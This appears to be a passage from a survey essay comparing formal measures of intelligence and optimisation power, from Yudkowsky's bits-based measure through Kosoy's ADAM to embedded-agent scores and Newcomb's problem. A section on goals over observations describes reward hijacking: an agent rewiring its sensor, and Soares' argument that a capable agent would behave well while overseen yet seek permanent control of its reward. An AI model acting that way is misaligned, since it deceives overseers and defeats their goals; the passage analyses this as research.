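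The default also depends on the setting. A commenter on *Towards Measures of Optimisation* points out that getting a taco is easy in Berkeley and hard in a desert, so the same person with the same wish needs far more optimisation power in the desert. The commenter also imagines two buttons, one that brings about the best possible world and one that produces a taco. Pressing the first counts as vastly more optimisation, although both are equally easy to press.

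Hanson asked how optimisation power differs from wealth and power, which also let people achieve improbable goals. One reply was that wealth is a way of outsourcing intelligence, as when someone buys a phone designed by engineers. But the measure then credits the buyer with the engineers' intelligence. *The mistake of conflating intelligence and power* gives the example of President Trump, whose power comes from a government that hundreds of millions of people consider legitimate rather than from being the best optimiser on Earth.

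In the framework of agents and environments, money, muscles and authority belong to the environment, and the policy determines how the agent uses them. If two agents start with the same body, budget and position, any lasting difference between their results must come from their policies. Someone who has only seen a rich agent and a poor one, each in its own surroundings, cannot make this comparison. But a buyer may want to include the effect of the body when a robot comes with its own arms, since a strong robot with a modest program may be the better purchase.

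### Rare, good and difficult

A rare result need not be much better than a common one. *How to measure optimisation power* (2012) describes a hypothetical AI whose solution is ten thousand bits harder to find than the human one but only slightly better. A commenter defends the measure on the grounds that little improvement is possible in that direction. Even if this is so, the extra ten thousand bits add very little value for someone who wants a better solution.

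Optimisation power and expected utility can rank actions differently. In an example by mattmacdermott and Gietelink Oldenziel, three outcomes with utilities 0, 3 and 4 are equally likely by default. One action always leads to the middle outcome, and another leads to the worst or the best with equal probability.

| | Expected utility | Optimisation power |
|---|---|---|
| Always the middle outcome | 3 | $\log_2 \tfrac{3}{2} \approx 0.58$ bits |
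| Worst or best, half the time each | 2 | $\tfrac12 \cdot 0 + \tfrac12 \log_2 3 \approx 0.79$ bits |

Someone with these utilities should choose the first action, but the second has more optimisation power. The measure therefore fails the first of our seven requirements, that the ranking should agree with the user's choice. Having only a ranking of outcomes also makes it hard to combine results over time. According to *Some Problems with Ordinal Optimization Frame*, the only way is to pick a quantile, such as the worst or the median day, which adds another arbitrary setting.

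A rare result need not be difficult to achieve either. Ord compares two tasks that both require an output of 10 million bits. In the first, all the bits must be the same. A few lines of code can do this, but only two strings qualify, so success takes 9,999,999 bits of optimisation power. In the second, the output must be a music file that sounds good. This is much harder, but far more strings qualify, so success takes fewer bits. A commenter on *How to measure optimisation power* compares subtraction with finding values that make a logical formula true, a problem for which nobody knew a fast general method. The two tasks can be set up so that a random guess is equally likely to succeed at either, and a pocket calculator then scores as high as a program that solves the logical problem.

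Yudkowsky replies that Ord's first task seems easy only because we immediately see a short program for it. A mind that could only submit strings and learn whether they passed would find it harder than the second task. He considers difficulty a more complicated notion that can be built on optimisation power by asking how easy it is to find an algorithm that solves the task. Kosoy's measure does something like this.

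### Two attempts to include utilities

Mattmacdermott and Gietelink Oldenziel wanted to keep the bits but also take account of how much better one outcome is than another. Coming second out of three should count for more, they argue, if the second outcome is nearly as good as the first than if it is nearly as bad as the third. Their own attempt measures utilities from the worst outcome, $x_w$, and calculates what share of the default expected utility above that level comes from outcomes at least as good as $x$:

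$$\mathrm{OP}_{\text{worst}}(x) = -\log_2 \frac{\sum_{u(y)\ge u(x)} p(y)\,[u(y)-u(x_w)]}{\sum_{y} p(y)\,[u(y)-u(x_w)]}.$$

Multiplying all utilities by a positive number or adding a constant doesn't change the result. But the formula fails in the case that motivated it. The worst of the three outcomes adds nothing to either sum, so the two sums are equal for the second best outcome, and it always gets 0 bits.

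The two authors also reject the formula because it is sensitive to outcomes that never happen. With utilities of 0, 3 and 4, the best outcome gets $\log_2 \tfrac{7}{4}$, or 0.81 bits. Adding a fourth outcome with a utility of −1,000 and a probability of zero raises that score to 1.58 bits, although the actual possibilities are the same. As the imaginary outcome gets worse, the score approaches Yudkowsky's original score, which here is $\log_2 3$, and does not become arbitrarily low as they write. The objection still stands, because an impossible outcome can cancel the effect of the utilities.

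They also consider a proposal by John Wentworth, who turns the utility function into a probability distribution in which each outcome's probability is proportional to $2^{u(x)}$. An efficient code gives short codewords to probable outcomes, so outcomes with high utility get the short ones. The average codeword for the results of an action then has a length of

$$-\mathbb{E}[u] + \log_2 \sum_x 2^{u(x)} .$$

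The second term is the same for all actions, so the action with the shortest average codeword has the highest expected utility. With utilities of 0, 3 and 4, the average is 1.64 bits for the certain middle outcome and 2.64 bits for the gamble. The ranking is now correct, but the difference of 1 bit is just the difference in expected utility. Doubling all the utilities doubles it to 2 bits, so the result again depends on the arbitrary unit of utility.

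### Seven requirements and an impossibility result

The second post asks whether any formula could do better. Let $p$ be the default distribution over a finite set of outcomes, $p_a$ and $p_b$ the distributions that two actions produce, and $u$ a utility function. Mattmacdermott and Gietelink Oldenziel require the following of a score $\mathrm{OP}(p, p_a, u)$:

1. It is continuous in $p$, $p_a$ and $u$.
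2. Multiplying $u$ by a positive number doesn't change it.
3. Adding a constant to $u$ doesn't change it.
4. It is zero whenever $p_a$ has the same expected utility as $p$.
5. It is higher for $p_a$ than for $p_b$ whenever $p_a$ has the higher expected utility.
6. The score of a mixture of $p_a$ and $p_b$ is the same mixture of their scores.
7. It is "interesting and not weird".

They then prove that a score meets the first six requirements if and only if it has the form

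$$\mathrm{OP}(p,p_a,u) = \mathbb{E}_{p_a}[v],$$

where $v$ is a version of $u$, rescaled and shifted so that its expected value under $p$ is zero, and depends continuously on $p$ and $u$. In other words, the score is an expected utility with a particular choice of unit and zero point. One example is the gain in expected utility over the default, divided by the difference between the best and the worst outcome.

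The seventh requirement is informal, so the post doesn't prove that all seven conflict, despite its title. The authors call their result only "moderately strong evidence" that a score with the first six properties can't be interesting. They most wanted a quantity that would offer insights utility functions don't, as Shannon's measure of information offers insights that probabilities alone don't.

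There is also a real contradiction if $u$ may rate all outcomes equally. The second requirement implies that shrinking any utility function towards zero leaves the score unchanged. At zero all outcomes are equally good, so the fourth requirement makes the score zero there. Continuity then makes the score zero for the original function too, which contradicts the fifth requirement. The theorem therefore needs to exclude utility functions that rate all outcomes equally, which is easy to do.

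The first six requirements lead back to expected utility. This is useful for choosing an agent, since such a score always ranks the options for one goal correctly. But it doesn't provide a natural unit for comparing different goals or environments, because many choices of $v$ meet the requirements. One such choice is to rescale rewards so that a random agent gets 0 and a perfect one gets 1.

One commenter doubts the fifth requirement because robbing someone at gunpoint and getting away with it may earn less than a menial job, yet seems to take more optimisation. The authors reply that we may want to give credit only for useful optimisation.

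They would rather give up the sixth requirement, following a suggestion by Scott Garrabrant. His measure is the smallest disturbance of the default that would have produced a result at least as good. If an agent changes the world a great deal when a small change would have been enough, the extra disturbance earns nothing. For improvements, the formula is

$$\mathrm{OP}_{+} = \min_{p' \text{ at least as good as } p_a} D(p \,\|\, p'),$$

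where $D(p\,\|\,p')$, the Kullback–Leibler divergence, is the average number of bits of evidence that an outcome drawn from $p$ provides for $p$ over $p'$. A similar term measures deterioration.

Consider a bet that a player wins half the time by default. Raising the chance of winning to 0.9 scores 0.74 bits, and raising it to 0.99 scores 2.33 bits. Winning with certainty scores infinity, because $p'$ then gives losing a probability of zero while $p$ gives it one half. An agent that always wins one trivial bet would therefore have an infinite average score over any set of environments that included that bet. Measuring the divergence in the other direction would give a certain win a score of 1 bit.

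### Goal-directed intelligence

So far we have assumed that we know the agent's goal. If we can choose the goal after seeing the result, any result looks like a success. For example, thirty coin tosses always produce some sequence, and an agent that had wanted exactly that sequence would score 30 bits. Yudkowsky proposes that we attribute a goal to something only if doing so shortens our description of what it does. Kosoy turned this idea into a measure of intelligence.

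Let $U$ be a computable goal that gives every complete history a utility, $\zeta$ a set of beliefs about the environment, and $\zeta_0$ the universal distribution. In the first version, the goal-directed intelligence of a policy $\pi$ is

$$g(\pi) = \sup_{U,\,\zeta}\Bigl[\;\min_{\pi' \text{ at least as good as } \pi} K(\pi') \;-\; K(U) \;-\; D(\zeta_0\,\|\,\zeta)\Bigr],$$

where "at least as good" means that $\pi'$ has at least as much expected utility as $\pi$ according to $U$ and $\zeta$. The first term is the length of the shortest policy that does as well as $\pi$. It measures how much a policy must contain to achieve such results. The second term is the length of the goal. The third is a charge for beliefs that differ from the universal distribution. The formula searches for the goal and beliefs that put the policy in the best light. If a policy's goal takes 300 bits to write down, its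 beliefs cost 200, and no policy shorter than 5,000 bits does as well, its score is at least 4,500.

This handles goals that merely reward whatever the agent does. One can turn the program for any policy into a goal that gives full utility for acting exactly as that policy would. But this goal is about as long as the policy, because one can recover the policy by checking which actions the goal rewards. The first two terms therefore cancel, and the result is close to zero. A stone also scores close to zero, because its policy, "never move", is very short and no score can exceed $K(\pi)$ by more than a constant. This bound holds because the policy itself is always one of those that do as well. The measure therefore meets the sixth requirement for a metric, that trivial agents should not score high through degenerate goals.

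The first version allows cheating by hiding the policy in the beliefs, although Kosoy believed that nobody could do this. For example, a policy could work through a fixed list of 1,000 random actions and ignore all observations. The beliefs could give a probability of 0.9 to a world that gives full reward until the first departure from the list and nothing afterwards, and 0.1 to the universal distribution. These beliefs resemble Leike and Hutter's dogmatic prior. The third term penalises them by at most $\log_2 10$, or 3.3 bits, however long the list is, because they still give the universal distribution a tenth of the weight. If the goal is total reward with a discount factor of 0.999, leaving the list within the first 1,000 steps lowers expected utility by at least 0.33, and better behaviour in other worlds can recover at most 0.1. Every policy that does as well must therefore contain the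 whole list, which gives this pointless policy a score not far below 1,000.

A later version prevents this. In *The Learning-Theoretic Agenda* (2023), Kosoy calls it the Algorithmic Descriptive Agency Measure, or ADAM:

$$g(\pi) = \sup_{U,\,M}\Bigl[\;\min_{\pi' \text{ at least as good as } \pi} K(\pi') \;-\; K(U,M)\Bigr].$$

The beliefs are now the universal distribution of some reference machine $M$, and the combined length of the goal and the description of $M$ is subtracted from the policy's score. A machine that assigns high probability to the world with the list has to contain the list, so the two terms cancel again.

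### How much the reference machine matters now

The Legg–Hutter score can change completely with the reference machine. ADAM uses one machine to measure program lengths and a separate one to define beliefs, and its formula searches over all choices of the belief machine. Suppose program lengths on two measuring machines differ by at most $c$ bits. Switching between them changes $K(\pi')$ and $K(U,M)$ by at most $c$ bits each, so no score can change by more than $2c$ bits.

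This guarantee is much better than the one for the Legg–Hutter score. Changing the measuring machine can't reverse the order of two agents if one leads by more than $4c$ bits, whereas the Legg–Hutter guarantee requires one agent's score to be more than $4^c$ times the other's. But if $c$ is a few hundred, as Kolmogorov thought reasonable, the new guarantee doesn't cover two agents that are 100 bits apart. An infinite score stays infinite on any measuring machine. A policy gets one if no computable policy does as well by the chosen goal and beliefs, and Kosoy calls such a policy perfectly goal-directed.

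### Prices for time and memory

A policy can be excellent and still have a short program. Searching every chess game to the end takes little code. If that program fits in 600 bits, no chess player can score more than 600 bits when judged by the goal of winning at chess, because the exhaustive search always does at least as well. A commenter on *The Learning-Theoretic Agenda* generalized this argument. A short program can approximate AIXI given enough time, and a few symbols can specify an enormous running time, so some very capable agents may have low scores. Kosoy agreed and expects this version of the measure to be only a toy model.

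The more realistic version replaces $K$ with a cost, $C$, that includes computation. A program first builds a circuit, and the circuit then chooses the agent's actions step by step. Five quantities count towards the cost: the length of the program, the time and memory it needs to build the circuit, and the time and memory the circuit needs to run. Kosoy compares building the circuit to training a model and running it to using the trained model. The cost is a weighted sum in which both times enter as logarithms, and the weights are the prices:

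$$C = \text{length} + a\log_2 t_{\text{build}} + b\, s_{\text{build}} + c\log_2 t_{\text{run}} + d\, s_{\text{run}} .$$

If the logarithm is scaled so that doubling the time counts as much as adding one bit to the program, then searching through all $n$-bit strings, which takes about $2^n$ steps, counts roughly as much as writing the right $n$ bits into the program.

If an exhaustive chess search takes $2^{170}$ steps per move, a penalty of one bit per doubling of running time adds only 170 bits to the search's 600, leaving memory aside. Even a superb chess program with a million bits of code could therefore not score above 770. At 1,000 bits per doubling, the limit rises to 170,600. The credit an agent gets for avoiding brute force thus depends almost entirely on the time penalty, which the user has to set. Kosoy thinks that raising the penalties on resources can lower a score by no more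 than a constant, and that a policy that is perfect under small penalties remains perfect under large ones.

### Facts and conjectures

*The Learning-Theoretic Agenda* lists a few properties of ADAM as easy to check. AIXI has an infinite score. A computable policy scores at most its own complexity, up to a constant, so one can read the score as the number of bits in the policy that contribute to its agency. Computable policies can have arbitrarily high scores, and changing the measuring machine changes a score by at most a constant. Kosoy knew little else about the measure at the time.

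Kosoy conjectures that chance rarely produces intelligence. A thousand coin tosses almost always produce a string with a complexity of about 1,000 bits, but a policy built from them should almost never have a high score. The random list of actions is a counterexample in the first version, because almost any thousand tosses would produce such a list. The question is open for ADAM. Kosoy also asks how closely the possible scores are spaced, and how high a policy with $n$ internal states can score. Such a policy has a complexity of at most about $n \log n$, which limits its score, but nobody knows whether these policies can come close to the limit.

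The most important conjecture for learning an agent's goal from its behaviour is that highly intelligent agents have well-defined goals. Kosoy first proposed that if two goals both explain a sufficiently intelligent policy, then pursuing one of them perfectly is nearly as good for the other, but soon thought that this was probably false as stated. The 2023 post instead conjectures that if the same policy is AIXI for two goals, then near any given history one goal is just a rescaled and shifted copy of the other. A commenter asked whether one could alter a goal slightly in situations that the best policy never reaches, and Kosoy accepted that this makes the conjecture "obviously false". For example, if an agent never presses a certain button, one can set the utility of every future after pressing it to zero, and the agent's behaviour is still optimal. Other versions may be true. For now, a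 high score shows that some short goal explains the behaviour well, but it doesn't guarantee that we can identify the goal.

### When the chooser wants something else

Every score in this section measures success by the agent's own goal. One commenter on *How to measure optimisation power* notes that this is the relevant goal for judging a hostile AI, but that discovering an agent's goal is a great unsolved problem. A high score also does not make an agent useful to someone with a different goal. Suppose one chess program scores 10,000 bits and aims to lose, while another scores 1,000 bits and aims to win. Someone who wants to win should buy the second, and a higher score would make the first even worse for them.

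One remedy is to replace the search in Kosoy's formula with the buyer's own goal and beliefs. Kosoy observes that the score is then essentially Yudkowsky's optimisation power, with policies as the outcomes and a default distribution that favours simple ones. The score also never contradicts expected utility. If the specialist has an expected value of 0.62 and the generalist 0.50, every policy that does at least as well as the specialist also does at least as well as the generalist, so the specialist's score is at least as high. But the two scores are equal if, for example, a 10-bit program achieves 0.70 and no shorter one achieves 0.50. The score therefore doesn't help a buyer who has already worked out the expected values to choose between the agents, though it does indicate whether a much simpler program would do as well.

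*Measuring Goal-Directedness* (MacDermott, Fox and colleagues, 2024) separates the pursuit of a goal from the difficulty of achieving it. Its measure, maximum entropy goal-directedness, adapts a technique for inferring goals from behaviour. The technique models the agent as favouring better options but otherwise being as random as possible, and the score is how much better this model predicts the agent's choices than chance does. If an agent always picks the better of two options, each choice adds at most 1 bit to the score, however much calculation it takes to find the better option. A thermostat could therefore get the maximum score. The paper gives algorithms for calculating the measure, including for a known utility function, so a buyer can check how consistently an agent pursues the buyer's own goal.

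Kosoy developed ADAM mainly to describe agents, not to help people choose between them. It is part of a plan for an AI that first finds the agents in its model of the universe, then picks out its user among them and infers what that user wants. Both versions of goal-directed intelligence start from a complete policy with a clear boundary between actions and observations, so finding an agent inside a universe first requires deciding which of the universe's computations belong to the agent.

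## Agents that are part of their environment

In all the measures compared so far, only observations, rewards and actions pass between the agent and the world. *Formalizing Embeddedness Failures in Universal Artificial Intelligence* (Wyeth and Hutter, 2025) compares AIXI to someone playing a video game, who watches a screen and presses buttons but doesn't expect the game to change the player. *Embedded Agency* (Demski and Garrabrant, 2019) calls such agents "dualistic". But a real program runs on a chip that can overheat or fail, and people can read, copy and rewrite the program.

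### What a policy leaves out

*Formalizing Two Problems of Realistic World-Models* (Soares, 2015) illustrates the difference with a game called Heating Up. An agent faces a box that holds ten prizes. It can take a single prize, or it can crack the box open and take all ten, but working out how to crack it requires an enormous calculation. The box also contains a thermometer, and if the agent gives off too much heat, the box destroys the prizes.

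Suppose two programs both crack the box. One stores the answer in memory and stays cool, so it gets 10. The other calculates the answer, overheats and gets 0. Their actions are the same in every situation, so they have the same policy and the same Legg–Hutter score. An evaluator could give each program its own version of the environment, with the heat built in, but then the agents would be taking different tests.

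This can change the choice between the specialist and the generalist. With weights of 0.6, 0.2 and 0.2, the specialist scores 0.62 and the generalist 0.50. If the specialist's calculations in A tend to burn out its processor, halving its value there to 0.45, its score falls to 0.35 and the generalist is the better choice.

An agent may also take great risks if it doesn't recognise that something outside it could alter its computer or memory, as Orseau and Ring warn. AIXI can learn that an action leads to low rewards, but it has no hypothesis in which the action stops it from being AIXI.

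### The environment returns the next program

Orseau and Ring's resource-bounded score already lets an agent choose the program that will run in its next turn. They embed the agent in two further steps. In the first, the agent only proposes its next program, and the environment decides which program actually runs. If $\pi'$ is the proposal and $h'$ the history after the current turn, the value becomes

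$$V(\pi_t, h) = \sum_{a,\,\pi'} \pi_t(a, \pi' \mid o_{t-1}) \sum_{o_t,\,\pi_{t+1}} \rho(o_t, \pi_{t+1} \mid h, a, \pi')\,\bigl[\gamma_t\, u(h') + V(\pi_{t+1}, h')\bigr].$$

As before, $\rho$ is the distribution over environments, $u$ is the utility and $\gamma_t$ is the weight of turn $t$. The program $\pi_{t+1}$ now comes from $\rho$. Some environments return the proposal unchanged. Others may write an observation into its memory, introduce a fault or erase it entirely.

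An agent of this kind can predict that engineers will give it new sensors or faster code next month and plan for the change, which AIXI can't do even in principle. The formula also no longer needs separate observations, because the environment can write anything directly into the agent's memory. But a separate and possibly infinite computer still runs the program, so the agent's thinking uses none of the environment's resources and produces no heat.

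### The environment also runs the program

The second step removes that computer. The agent becomes a set of bits somewhere in the world, and whatever laws govern the world also determine what those bits do next. The final definition is

$$\pi^* = \arg\max_{|\pi_1| \le \tilde l} V(\pi_1), \qquad V(\pi_{<t}) = \sum_{\pi_t} \rho(\pi_t \mid \pi_{<t})\,\bigl[\gamma_t\, u(\pi_{1:t}) + V(\pi_{1:t})\bigr].$$

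Here $\pi_1$ is the agent's initial program and $\pi_t$ is the content of its part of the world at time $t$. The list of all contents before $t$ is $\pi_{<t}$, and $\pi_{1:t}$ also includes the content at $t$. A program's score is the expected utility of everything that happens once someone has put its bits into the world, summed over time with weights $\gamma_t$. The formula has no sum over the agent's choices, because the agent's thinking is now one of the processes that $\rho$ describes.

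There is no longer a time limit, because the world determines how much computing gets done. The only remaining limit is $\tilde l$, on the length of the initial program. Without it, the best program might be infinitely long. Orseau and Ring interpret it as the number of bits the programmers are prepared to write. It applies only at the start, and the agent may later grow to any size the world allows.

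Heating Up fits this framework easily. The program that calculates the answer warms its surroundings, the thermometer reacts, and the program scores lower than the one that remembers the answer. The score also avoids a puzzle about self-reference, in which an agent that calculates the effects of its actions changes the world by calculating. Orseau and Ring compare the results of different initial programs, and a good program may or may not reason about itself.

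### A pattern that must survive

Orseau and Ring illustrate the definition with the Game of Life, a grid of cells that are either live or dead. At each step, a live cell stays live if two or three of its eight neighbours are live, and a dead cell becomes live if exactly three are. The agent starts as a square of $\tilde l$ cells, for example 20 by 20 for a limit of 400 bits. The cells around the square may start in any state. Some pattern inside the square is the agent's "heart", and the utility is 1 at every step while the heart exists and 0 afterwards. Gliders, small patterns that travel across the grid, can destroy the heart.

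If the heart is a block of two by two live cells, it never changes when undisturbed, because each live cell has three live neighbours and no dead cell nearby has more than two. If gliders arrive from outside with a 1% chance of destroying an unprotected block at each step, and the weights $\gamma_t$ are multiplied by 0.999 at each step, the block scores about 0.09. Life also has small patterns called eaters, which can absorb a glider that comes from the right direction and then recover their shape. A ring of eaters that stops nine gliders out of ten would raise the score to about 0.50. To do better, the initial pattern might have to detect gliders and react to them, and Orseau and Ring expect that survival could require sophisticated learning if $\tilde l$ is large enough.

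In an otherwise empty grid, however, the bare block gets the maximum score of 1 by doing nothing, like the stone whose goal is to lie still. Embedding the agent therefore doesn't solve the problem of degenerate goals. Whether this score measures anything like intelligence depends on $u$ and on the assumptions about the surroundings built into $\rho$.

### Constraining the dynamics

Kosoy similarly argues in *Intelligence Metrics and Decision Theories* that the framework seems too general unless something constrains $\rho$. Nothing in the definition requires the world to have stable laws, or the agent's bits to work as a computer. Wyeth and Hutter also doubt that a theory with so few assumptions is a useful theory of intelligence. Soares adds that users of the formula must supply a $\rho$ that already contains their beliefs about the world, so it gives little guidance on how an agent should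 form such beliefs.

The forum post *what makes a theory of intelligence useful* argues that the best initial bits probably depend on the machine. The best pattern in the Game of Life may be very different from the best program for a laptop, just as a program written for one operating system may not run on another. This dependence is a serious weakness in a universal definition of intelligence. It matters less to a buyer, who knows which machine the agent will run on and wants a score for that machine.

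Kosoy's remedy is to update the universal distribution on a model of the world, as described in the section on reference machines. The model can take several forms. A constraint model only rules out some changes. For example, it might require a computer to follow its circuit diagram while allowing any input. A complete model gives a probability for every next state, given all the earlier ones. A dynamics model gives fixed laws but no initial conditions, like the rules of the Game of Life without a starting grid.

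Because the world follows the model until the agent's program is in place, the computer will probably keep working afterwards, and the program's effects become predictable. But the computer can still break, because the model doesn't guarantee anything about the future. Kosoy's constraint therefore excludes most of the lawless worlds that make Orseau and Ring's score hard to interpret, while still allowing the agent to die.

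Lewandowski, Ramesh and colleagues (2025), in *The World Is Bigger!*, constrain the dynamics differently. They require a world that can run any program and in which each cell's next state depends only on nearby cells, as in Life. Such a world is always larger than any agent inside it. Their measure, interactivity, is the complexity of the agent's future behaviour minus its complexity given the past:

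$$I = K(\text{future}) - K(\text{future} \mid \text{past}).$$

They prove that an agent's memory limits its interactivity. In an experiment, agents that saw only their own actions tried to maximise an approximation of interactivity. Deep networks with only linear layers kept their interactivity high, and larger ones reached higher levels, while the interactivity of the usual nonlinear networks collapsed.

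Interactivity is a poor guide to choosing an agent. A program that repeats the same list of 1,000 random bits forever adapts to nothing, yet its interactivity over the next 1,000 steps is nearly 1,000, because the list is complex but the past contains a copy of it. Lewandowski and colleagues also assume that the world affects the agent only through its inputs, so although the agent is inside the world, nothing there can break it except by sending it observations. They prove that this assumption makes the agent equivalent to an ordinary policy in an ordinary environment.

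### Why goals over observations invite tampering

The agent can also interfere with the world's side of the boundary. Soares imagines a designer who wants people to be happy and rewards an agent whenever its camera shows smiling faces. A capable agent would put a photograph of smiling faces in front of the lens and keep it there.

Suppose that a user wants diamonds, and a sensor gives an agent a reward of up to 1 per round, depending on how many diamonds it detects. One agent makes diamonds and receives 0.6 per round. Another spends ten rounds rewiring the sensor and then receives 1 per round. After 100 rounds the first agent has 60 and the second has 90, so a score based on rewards ranks the agent that made no diamonds higher. *Asymptotically Unambitious Artificial General Intelligence* (2020) describes AIXI as eventually degenerating into such "reward hijacking".

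Punishing the agent whenever someone catches it tampering may only postpone the problem. Soares argues that a sufficiently capable agent would behave well while people controlled the reward, but would look for a way to take control permanently. A better sensor helps only if making diamonds remains the easiest way to get a high reading from it, and designers are bad at foreseeing the alternatives. In an experiment by Bird and Layzell, an evolutionary search meant to design a circuit that oscillates instead produced a radio that picked up oscillations from nearby computers.

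### Defining a goal over the world

To count diamonds rather than sensor readings, the utility function must take the state of the world as its input. Orseau and Ring's formula allows this. They point out that $\pi_t$ can cover the entire environment after the first step, so the utility could be, for example, the number of live cells in the whole grid.

Counting live cells is easy because the grid consists of cells. Soares considers a goal that seems almost as clear: the number of carbon atoms bonded to four other carbon atoms, added up over time. But if the environment is an arbitrary program, someone first has to find the carbon atoms in it. One program may store a list of particles, and another a quantum wave function in which certain patterns correspond only roughly to atoms. Soares calls this problem ontology identification, and it has no general solution. The list of possible worlds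 must also include the real one, whose physics may differ from our current theories, as quantum mechanics differed from Newton's.

Kosoy names the relevant quantities in the model. If the model has a variable for each atom, the utility function can refer to those variables. This works as long as the model is right, but if physics turns out to be different, the goal may no longer refer to anything. In *Infra-Bayesian physicalism*, Kosoy and Appel later proposed hypotheses that describe both physical states and the results of computations. Their bridge transform, a mathematical operation, determines which computations the physical world is running, which helps locate the agent in it.

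The problem is much smaller for someone comparing two agents in a simulator. The evaluator wrote the simulator, knows which variable holds the number of diamonds, and can read it without relying on the agent's sensor, so an agent doesn't raise its score by rewiring that sensor. The general problem returns when the evaluator averages over all computable worlds or has to judge results in the real world.

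### Versions of AIXI that can model themselves

An embedded agent should also be able to consider the world that contains it. Soares uses the example of a predictor that considers only programs that take at most $t$ steps per turn to show why this is hard. The predictor needs more than $t$ steps to check all of these programs, so a program that simulates a world containing the predictor takes too many steps to be one of them. The predictor therefore assigns zero probability to its own existence. AIXI has the same problem because it considers only computable worlds but is not computable itself.

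Wyeth and Hutter examine the most direct repair, joint AIXI, which uses one universal distribution to predict both its observations and its own actions. They prove that for some sequences of actions, its predictions never converge to the correct rule, even when that rule is just that the reward equals the agent's last action, 0 or 1. Nobody knows whether joint AIXI would ever choose those sequences. If the predicted probabilities are rescaled at each step to add up to 1, the agent does learn every deterministic environment.

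A more successful repair uses a reflective oracle, an imaginary device that answers questions about programs that can also consult it. A program might consult the oracle about whether the program will print 1, then do the opposite of what the oracle predicts. The oracle avoids the contradiction by answering at random, so that the program prints 1 half the time and "one half" is the correct prediction. *Limit-Computable Grains of Truth for Arbitrary Computable Extensive-Form (Un)Known Games* (Wyeth, Hutter and colleagues, 2025) uses such oracles to construct a set of strategies that includes every computable strategy and the best strategies for agents who are uncertain which strategies in the set the others use. A program can approximate the whole construction with guesses that eventually settle.

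*Embedded Universal Predictive Intelligence* extends this to agents that predict their own actions along with everything else, and so can learn about similar agents by observing themselves. But it explicitly leaves out cases in which the agent or the environment modifies the agent's policy. Wyeth and Hutter consider the approach with reflective oracles excellent, but say its main limitation is that it still assumes unlimited computation. The agents can believe in a world that contains them, but physical effects in that world, such as overheating, can't disrupt their computation.

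### Environments that single out one program

When an environment has access to the agent's program, rewards can depend on the program itself. Orseau and Ring point out that for every agent there is an environment that always gives it a reward of 0 and always gives every other agent 1. No agent can therefore do as well as every other in all environments, even in the long run. Unlike the buddy environments in the section on reference machines, which reacted to an action, this environment penalizes a specific program, so an agent could escape the penalty by adding a line that doesn't change its behavior.

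An evaluator could exclude such environments as unfair. Decision theorists often call a problem fair if the payoffs depend only on what the agent does or would do, and not on how its program is written. This restriction is meant to exclude arbitrary discrimination, and it removes Orseau and Ring's example. But it also removes Heating Up, where ordinary physics causes two programs with the same behaviour to get different rewards, because one of them runs hot.

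Another option is to keep these environments and rely on their low weight. An environment that discriminates against one agent has to contain a description of that agent, so its weight is typically around $2^{-1000}$ if the agent's program is 1,000 bits long. Each such environment also has a mirror image that rewards only that agent. If the two have equal weight, every agent gets the same total from the pair, and the ranking doesn't change. But an environment can discriminate against all programs longer than 1,000 bits with a very short rule, and the reference machine determines whether that environment or its mirror image has the greater weight.

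### Testing agents on what they would do

Evaluators can also deliberately include environments that react to the agent's program. *Extending Environments to Measure Self-reflection in Reinforcement Learning* (Alexander, Castaneda and colleagues, 2021) defines an extended environment as one that can simulate the agent and base its rewards on what the agent would do in other situations. The paper applies the Legg–Hutter formula to these environments, with total rewards between −1 and 1, and proposes the result as a measure of self-reflection.

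The new score can distinguish between agents that behave identically in every ordinary environment. Suppose one agent always chooses "up". A second agent also chooses "up", but would choose "down" if it had already done so, which never happens. An extended environment can simulate this impossible situation and reward only the first agent.

In their Tempting Button environment, a button appears in a quarter of the rounds, and pushing it earns 1 while ignoring it costs 1. In the other rounds, the environment simulates what the agent would do if there were a button. It pays 1 if the agent would leave the button alone and −1 if it would push it. An agent that pushes with probability $p$ averages

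$$\tfrac14(2p-1) + \tfrac34(1-2p) = \tfrac12 - p$$

per round, so the best policy is never to push, even though each push pays off at once.

| Agent | Average reward per round |
|---|---|
| Never pushes | 0.50 |
| Pushes half the time | 0 |
| PPO | −0.24 |
| Q-learning | −0.45 |
| DQN | −0.47 |
| A2C | −0.50 |
| Always pushes | −0.50 |

The last four agents listed by name rather than by description are standard learning algorithms, which Alexander and colleagues ran for 100,000 steps. All four did worse than tossing a coin, because they learned from the rounds with a button and could not determine why they lost in the others. But the agent with the top score never pushes the button, which requires no self-reflection. Alexander and colleagues accept that such environments are too simple to serve as practical benchmarks on their own.

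They therefore combined extended environments with CartPole, a standard task in which an agent balances a pole on a moving cart. In one version, the agent has two identical sets of controls and is penalized if it uses a different set from the one it would have used if all its past rewards had been zero. They also tested a modification called the reality check, which makes an agent check whether it would have taken the actions in its history and, if not, repeat its first action forever. DQN and PPO both did significantly better with the reality check, both in the version with two sets of controls and in another that rewarded them for acting as if they learned half as fast.

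The reality check never changes what an agent does in an ordinary environment, so the agent's Legg–Hutter score stays the same. The check helps here because the simulated copy soon freezes, which makes it easy to learn what the environment rewards. An environment that punished freezing would reverse the result, and Alexander and colleagues concede that the reference machine determines which kind of environment gets more weight. They consider environments that punish freezing contrived, but someone who never expects to encounter an environment that simulates agents could also call the ones where the check helps contrived.

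*What makes a theory of intelligence useful* suggests that theories designed for environments whose behavior depends directly on the agent's policy have an advantage only in a narrow range of problems, mainly those with simple programs that someone can copy perfectly. Yet anyone who has a program's file can run a copy before deciding whether to deal with it. Suppose a client might test the specialist in B, see it do badly and refuse to employ it anywhere, but would accept the generalist. With environment weights of 0.6, 0.2 and 0.2, the specialist's expected value is 0.62 if the client doesn't test it and 0 if the client does. The generalist's is 0.50 either way, so it is the better choice if the probability of a test exceeds about 0.19.

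## Scoring the decision to build an agent

The client who tests the specialist reacts to an existing program. Someone could also predict which program a developer will install and act on that prediction before the program runs. It is unclear whether the program should get credit for what others do because of such predictions. *Intelligence Metrics and Decision Theories* treats this as a question about an AI programmer's decision of what code to put into a robot. Kosoy proposes scoring the code by the quality of that decision. Philosophers disagree about how to evaluate decisions, and each decision theory yields its own metric.

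### Three theories of decision

The disagreement is clearest in Newcomb's problem, which Robert Nozick introduced to philosophers in 1969. In the version in *What Nozick Did for Decision Theory* (Schmidtz and Wright, 2008), a transparent box holds $1,000 and an opaque box holds either $1,000,000 or nothing. A player may take only the opaque box ("one-boxing") or both boxes ("two-boxing"). A predictor has already put the million in the opaque box if it expected the player to one-box, and left it empty otherwise. Suppose the predictor is right 99% of the time, whichever choice the player makes.

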